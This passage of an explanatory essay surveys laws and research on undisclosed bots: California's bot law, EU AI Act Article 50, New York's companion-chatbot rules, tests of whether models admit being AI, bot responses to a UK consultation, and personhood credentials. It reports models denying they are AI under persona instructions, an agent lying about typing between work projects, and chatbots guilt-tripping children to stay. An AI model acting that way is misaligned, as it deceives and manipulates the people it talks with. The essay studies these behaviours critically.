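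These conditions leave out several of the bots described earlier. Ashley Madison would probably have broken the law, because it used its bots to sell credits. But the Zurich accounts on r/ChangeMyView weren't selling anything, and most of their arguments presumably had nothing to do with an election. Muse told Usman that Robb was at home, but neither Robb nor Meta seems to have set out to mislead him.

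The law also sets no penalty of its own, so the state would have to rely on its general law against unfair competition. There is no well-known case of anyone paying a penalty. Operators may still be breaking the law, because victims can't complain about a bot they haven't noticed. The FTC acted against Ashley Madison's owner without relying on a bot law.

Early versions of AB 410, the bill that would redefine "bot", dropped the test of intent. They required a bot to identify itself at first contact and to answer truthfully if someone asked what it was.

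### What the EU has required since August 2026

The European Union's AI Act does not depend on intent either. Under Article 50, a company that provides an AI system meant to talk directly with people must design it so that they learn they are dealing with an AI by the start of the first interaction. This rules out the late disclosure that preserved most of the loan sales in Luo and colleagues' experiment. The company can skip the notice if a reasonably well-informed and observant person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI, and some systems legally authorized for fighting crime are exempt.

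Article 50 also contains duties about AI-generated material, which start at slightly different times.

| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are talking to an AI | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark AI-generated text, sound and images so that software can recognise them | Providers | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Disclose deepfakes, and AI-generated text on matters of public interest | Organisations that use the system | 2 August 2026 |

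The last duty has an exception for text. As the compliance company Dastra explains, a publisher need not disclose AI text that a human has reviewed if somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A person who reviews and approves a language model's article is thus treated much like its author, whereas a chatbot's replies reach the user without such a review.

The dates caused some confusion because the EU amended the Act just before Article 50 took effect. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, has applied since 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt. It postponed the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those in medical devices, to December 2027 or August 2028, but left most of Article 50 on schedule. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm briefing, points out that national authorities can now enforce Article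 50 whether or not a system counts as high-risk. The text of the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), contains the only delay to Article 50, which gave providers of existing generative systems four extra months, until 2 December, to start marking their output.

The Omnibus also clarified which authorities supervise which AI systems. The European Commission's AI Office alone supervises a chatbot if the same company, or group of companies, developed both the chatbot and the general-purpose model it runs on. The office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms. National authorities generally supervise the rest, including a dating company's bot built on another company's model. The bots most likely to go undisclosed therefore fall mostly under the national authorities of the 27 member states.

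In June 2026, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling. Dastra says companies can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. But under the preamble to the Omnibus, such codes have "limited legal effect", and following one creates no presumption that a company has obeyed the law.

### Where Article 50 would miss

Article 50 applies only to AI systems, and the Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules written by people. That could exclude Ashley Madison's bots, which sent stock lines on a schedule, and perhaps ELIZA too. How the software works hardly matters to a man paying to answer a woman who doesn't exist. California's definition includes these bots because it depends only on whether an account is automated.

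The exemption for research is another gap. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with its amendments marked, includes an exemption for systems developed and used for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". A team like the one in Zurich could argue that its bots qualify, though this is contestable because the people on Reddit were not in a laboratory and the team used commercial models. The law therefore can't be counted on to settle whether covert experiments are acceptable.

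A more basic objection is that Article 50 makes companies disclose that a chatbot is a machine, but not what its purpose is. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a label made no meaningful difference to persuasion, but a statement of the chatbot's purpose did. The label is still useful because it lets people decide whether to talk to a machine at all, as the borrowers who hung up did. Lawmakers who want to limit persuasion itself would also need to make companies state who is paying for the chatbot and what it is meant to achieve.

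The duty is only four months old, so it has no real enforcement record yet. Large companies with a product to protect will probably comply. Fraudsters already break more serious laws, so omitting the label adds little to their risk.

### New York's rules for companions

New York requires more of companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. Since November 2025, their operators have had to remind users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours, that they are not talking to a human. The repetition allows for users who forget the first notice.

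A newer law, S9051B, limits what a chatbot may do even when the user knows it is a chatbot. Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October 2026. It restricts twelve categories of features for users under 18, including simulated emotions, flattery, personal opinions and using something a child confided earlier. A memo from the bill's sponsor describes chatbots that act sad when young users try to leave, to make them feel guilty and stay.

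A label would do little about this, because people can stay attached to a program even when they know what it is, as some of ELIZA's users did. Restricting the behaviour makes more sense.

The law has its own difficulties. Its definition covers generative systems that hold ongoing, adaptive conversations, so it can include general-purpose assistants that nobody markets as friends. Companies must also treat each user as a child until the user proves to be an adult, so they must ask adults for evidence of their age. Brinsa wrote in November that the deadline for compliance was still unsettled, so nobody has yet been able to enforce the law.

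### Asking the machine

An operator can leave out a legally required notice, so Gausen and colleagues want the model itself to disclose that it is an AI whenever somebody asks directly. Similarly, a 2024 Utah law requires many businesses to disclose their use of generative AI to consumers who ask.

Gausen and colleagues expect a program to disclose what it is only when a user directly asks whether it is a human or a machine. If asked "Are you a human?", it should admit that it isn't, even in the middle of a role-play. "Are you my girlfriend?" doesn't require disclosure, because a program can play that part without denying what it is. Neither does "What was your childhood like?" Barry's question about whether Julia was "synthetic" is clear enough, but a model might easily treat his "real or Memorex" as a joke rather than a direct question.

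Researchers tested six current models in text: GPT-4o, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek V3, Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen3 Next and Hume's EVI, a system designed for speech. They wrote 20 ways of asking a model whether it was human or an AI, and 35 sets of instructions, then ran each combination ten times, for 7,000 answers per model. They also put the questions to GPT-4o and EVI aloud, in six synthetic voices. Another copy of GPT-4o sorted the answers into clear admissions, evasions and claims to be human. Its labels matched those of human markers on 198 of 200 answers.

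| What the model's instructions told it | How often it admitted to being an AI (text) |
|---|---|
| Be a helpful assistant | Almost always for most models, much less for EVI |
| Be a named person, such as Jane, aged 20 | Under half the time for most models |
| Be Jane and never break character | Less often still |
| Be Jane and never say you are an AI | Under 1.5% of the time for every model |

The models in the second row had no instructions to hide anything. A company that gives its customer service bot a name and a friendly manner could therefore unintentionally end up with one that denies being a machine. Longer character descriptions lowered the disclosure rate further. Speech had a less consistent effect. GPT-4o admitted to being an AI more often aloud than in text, but EVI's results were mixed.

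Gausen and colleagues then added "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to the instructions. Even with this instruction, models that were also told to hide that they were AI admitted it less than 25% of the time, and often never.

### What a denial is worth

An honest admission tells people that they are talking to a bot, but they also need to know how much to trust a denial. Suppose 20% of the strangers who write to someone are bots, and every human truthfully denies being one. The table gives the chance that a stranger who does not admit to being a bot is one anyway.

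| How often bots admit it when asked | Chance that a stranger who doesn't is a bot |
|---|---|
| 99% | about 0.2% |
| 50% | about 11% |
| 1.5% | about 20% |

In the last row, asking achieves nothing, because the chance was already 20% before the question. That row is the most realistic one for fraud, because a fraudster chooses the instructions. Asking could even do harm. If people learn that AI systems always admit what they are, they may trust a false denial more than they would have trusted silence.

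Gausen and colleagues argue that a model trained to answer honestly about its identity keeps that habit wherever a company installs it, unlike a label on a website. This is a good reason to train the habit, but one line of instructions removed it from every model they tested. They suggest rewarding honest answers in training, practising against hostile instructions, or adding a filter that catches questions about identity. These measures could work for models a company runs on its own computers. But anyone can download four of the six models tested, and an operator with a copy can train the honesty out again.

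They also considered a standard password, such as "AI alert", that would make any model identify itself. They decided against it because many people would never hear of it and attackers would know exactly which phrase to suppress.

Some developers have set their own rules on disclosure. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, even when a business has given it another name and personality. OpenAI's usage policies of March 2023, since revised several times, required its customers to make their chatbots disclose that they were AI. Training a model to be honest about being an AI can protect users even when a customer neglects disclosure. A contract also lets the developer cut off customers who break the rules, if the developer finds out.

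Neither kind of promise shows how a model behaves. The agent in Gressel and colleagues' romance experiment ran partly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model, and told a sceptical participant that it was typing between work projects. Gausen and colleagues did not test Claude, and the models they tested are no longer the newest. They also asked only single questions in English, whereas people usually ask after a long conversation.

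The larger limit is that people have to think of asking whether they are talking to a machine. Even Jones and Bergen's judges, whose task was to find the machine, seldom asked. Usman had no reason to ask whether a keyboard seller was human. Gausen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and hope that public campaigns would lead more people to ask.

### Ninety thousand answers about vapes

Platforms and other website owners can look for bots without help from the operator or the user, because they can see IP addresses, exact times and the route someone takes through a form. A consultation by the UK's Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) shows how useful these records can be.

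From October to December 2023, the UK's Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) consulted the public on its plans for smoking and youth vaping. *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports 118,756 responses. DHSC decided that 90,835 came from automated programs and analysed only the other 27,921. The programs filled in forms and did not converse with anyone, so they were not undisclosed bots like those in the earlier cases, and neither California's law nor Article 50's duty to inform people in conversation would clearly apply to them.

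DHSC recognised the automated responses because their data did not fit the path a person would take when completing the form by hand. Many were also duplicates, sent in quick succession from a small number of internet addresses. Nobody had to judge whether the answers sounded human, and the responses contained no text to judge.

Public health researchers Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore published a study of the episode in *Tobacco Control* in October 2026, using a freedom of information request to learn how the programs had answered. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), all the flagged responses consisted only of ticked boxes, although the form had 27 spaces for comments. All but two answered only three questions, and more than 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes.

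With the flagged responses included, 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions. The government excluded those responses, which left 79.6% in favour, and the ban went ahead.

### What nobody could check

The 76% figure has come to sound more certain as it has been repeated. DHSC made the classification and had published the count by February 2024, but the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) presents it as Maani and Gilmore's finding. The researchers could not check it. DHSC first refused their request for all the responses because of the cost, then refused details of the flagged ones under exemptions in freedom of information law. It finally released the answers without the technical data behind the classification.

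*Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’* (Bowthorpe, 2026) attributes the responses to artificial intelligence, as the Guardian did. But the study does not identify the technology, and ticking the same three boxes 90,000 times does not require AI. Maani and Gilmore could not tell who was responsible, but they thought the pattern suggested a coordinated campaign and compared it with earlier tobacco industry efforts to influence consultations.

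Still, the outcome would change only if DHSC were badly wrong about the flagged responses. If all 27,921 accepted respondents answered the question about disposable vapes, about 22,200 supported restrictions. More than 16,000 of the flagged responses would have to be from real opponents to remove that majority, and it is hard to see how so many people could have sent the same answers by an impossible route.

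The number of bots that DHSC missed is much less certain. Maani told the Guardian that "what we can't catch, we don't know about." A spokesperson said DHSC's controls "worked effectively in this case", which is true of the programs it caught. But a more careful operator could have followed the form's normal order, spread the answers over eight weeks and many internet addresses, and had a language model write a different comment for each one. Those responses would be among the 27,921.

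### Detection as a policy

The vape programs were easy to detect because they were cheap and crude. Social media companies face bots that hold conversations and change their behavior, run by people who notice when a filter catches them. Classifiers are trained on past bots, so they become less accurate as operators adapt. Reddit's filters missed 13 of the 34 Zurich accounts.

On a large platform, even rare mistakes affect many people. If a platform has 100 million accounts, 5% of which are bots, a classifier that wrongly flags one human in a thousand would flag 95,000 people. Discarding a doubtful response to a consultation does little harm, but somebody who loses an account may lose years of messages or a source of income. Platforms could reduce the harm by slowing down doubtful accounts or asking their owners for more evidence, and suspending the accounts only if that fails.

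Simple barriers have drawbacks too. Maani and Gilmore mention limits on the number of responses from one internet address, and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out programs. An address limit would also block students who share a connection in a hall of residence. CAPTCHAs are hard for some people with disabilities and increasingly easy for AI. Azzurra Moores, of the think tank Demos, told the Guardian that every barrier against bots also makes it harder for real people to take part.

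The marks that Article 50 now requires could help platforms, because software could search for them. They will work better for pictures and sound than for chat. A mark in text is usually a faint statistical pattern in the choice of words, and a 20-word message can hold very little of it. Rewording the message weakens the pattern, and an operator who runs a downloaded model can avoid adding it.

The hardest objection to answer is that DHSC and the platforms keep their detection methods secret. They have a good reason, since operators would use a published list of signs to avoid detection. But outsiders can't measure hit rates or false-alarm rates, as critics could with Botometer. An independent auditor could measure both without publishing the method by releasing a known number of test bots on a platform, enlisting known humans, and counting how many of each the platform flags. Somebody would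 have to keep updating the test bots so that they stayed as good as the real ones.

### Proving that an account has a person behind it

A website could ask people to show that they are human instead of trying to detect bots. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose a way for people to do this without giving the website their names.

A person first goes to an issuer, which might be a government office that already checks passports. The issuer confirms that the person is real and has not enrolled before. The person's phone then creates a secret number, k, which never leaves the phone, and sends the issuer a matching public number to put on a list.

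When the person joins a website, the phone combines the secret with the website's name, s, to calculate a pseudonym:

n = F(k, s)

Here F is a function that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse, so nobody can recover k from n. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the website check that n comes from a secret belonging to someone on the list without revealing who that person is.

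A person always gets the same pseudonym on a given website, so they can't open a second account or come back after a ban. They get a different pseudonym on each website, so two companies can't match the pseudonyms. Even the issuer can't tell where the person has used the credential.

This scheme is attractive because better writing doesn't defeat it. A language model that imitates a person's slang and spelling still can't appear in person at a passport office. Running 34 accounts on a forum that asked for credentials would take 34 people who were willing to share theirs or careless with them, whereas the Zurich team only had to register its accounts.

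### Rented, excluded or watched

A credential proves that a person enrolled, but a bot may still be writing the messages. Robb, for example, could have held one and still let Muse use his account. Adler and colleagues recognise that people may lend or sell credentials. Limiting each person to one makes buying them more expensive, but it doesn't stop an organisation with enough people, such as the Internet Research Agency. Romance-fraud compounds could also force their captive workers to enrol.

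Privacy depends on the issuers and websites as well as the mathematics. An issuer has to check identities or collect biometric data, and a thief or a government might want those records. Some websites will be tempted to ask for a name along with the credential, and the pseudonym would then no longer protect the user. A small number of issuers could also gain the power to decide who may speak online. Adler and colleagues recommend having several issuers, although a person could then hold several credentials.

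A forum that required credentials would exclude some people even if everyone behaved well. Hundreds of millions of people have no official identity document, and others have no suitable phone, so the forum would keep them out along with the bots. Making the credential optional would let them in, but other users might then treat them as probable machines.

The largest attempt so far is World, formerly Worldcoin, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. It photographs people's irises with a metal sphere called the Orb to stop anyone enrolling twice, and it had verified more than ten million people by 2025. The objections have proved realistic. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting data there, and by then journalists had reported a black market in verified accounts.

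Other projects start from existing documents. EU countries are due to offer their citizens digital identity wallets by the end of 2026. These wallets could let people prove a single fact, such as their age. New York's companion law will create demand for this kind of proof. After the Zurich experiment, Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said the company would use outside services to check that users were human without learning their names. None of this has yet produced a credential that most websites accept, so any effect on undisclosed bots is still a prediction.

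### Studying covert persuasion with consent

All of these checks need to be tested on people who don't expect a bot, which raises the same dispute over consent as the Zurich experiment. Telling them about the bot beforehand would spoil the test, but people can agree to take part in a study without knowing everything about it.

Yan and colleagues described their study truthfully but vaguely, whereas Gressel and colleagues falsely told participants that both partners were human. The vague description is easier to defend and better science, because a researcher's assurance gives participants a reason for trust that they would not have outside the study.

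Experiments might be more like ordinary life if more time passed between consent and deception. Researchers could recruit a panel whose members agree that a study may mislead them within the next year about whom they are talking to. Most would probably stop thinking about it within weeks, though that needs checking. Some members should never meet a bot, and everyone should later answer a neutral question about whether anything had seemed odd. Answers from the members who met no bot would provide the false-alarm rate that many studies lack.

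Consent from a panel would not cover everyone else who can read a comment on an open forum, so the bots would have to stay in groups where every member had agreed, such as the private copy of Mastodon that the Notre Dame researchers built. Researchers should promptly tell participants the truth and let them withdraw their data. They could also ban bots from claiming invented trauma, which would have excluded the worst of the Zurich comments and made the results easier to interpret.

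Such a study could give the same bot to people who have a warning, people who have none and people who see a label, which could settle a question that separate experiments have left open. It would be slower than releasing bots on Reddit, as the Zurich team did, and would miss people who never volunteer for research. But the Zurich team lost more than that when it decided not to publish its full paper.

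### The cost to real people

Without checks they can trust, people have to protect themselves by being suspicious. Gausen and colleagues worry that this could become a permanent and tiring habit. Suspicion also harms people wrongly accused of being bots, especially if they are polite or know a lot. They have no easy way to clear themselves, since a bot could also deny being one.

Ignoring everyone who seems artificial is a poor policy while bots are a minority. Suppose someone answers 20 strangers a month, one of whom is a bot, and stops replying to any who seem artificial. If this person were as accurate as the players of "Human or Not?", they would drop the bot three times in five, but they would also drop about five of the 19 humans every month.
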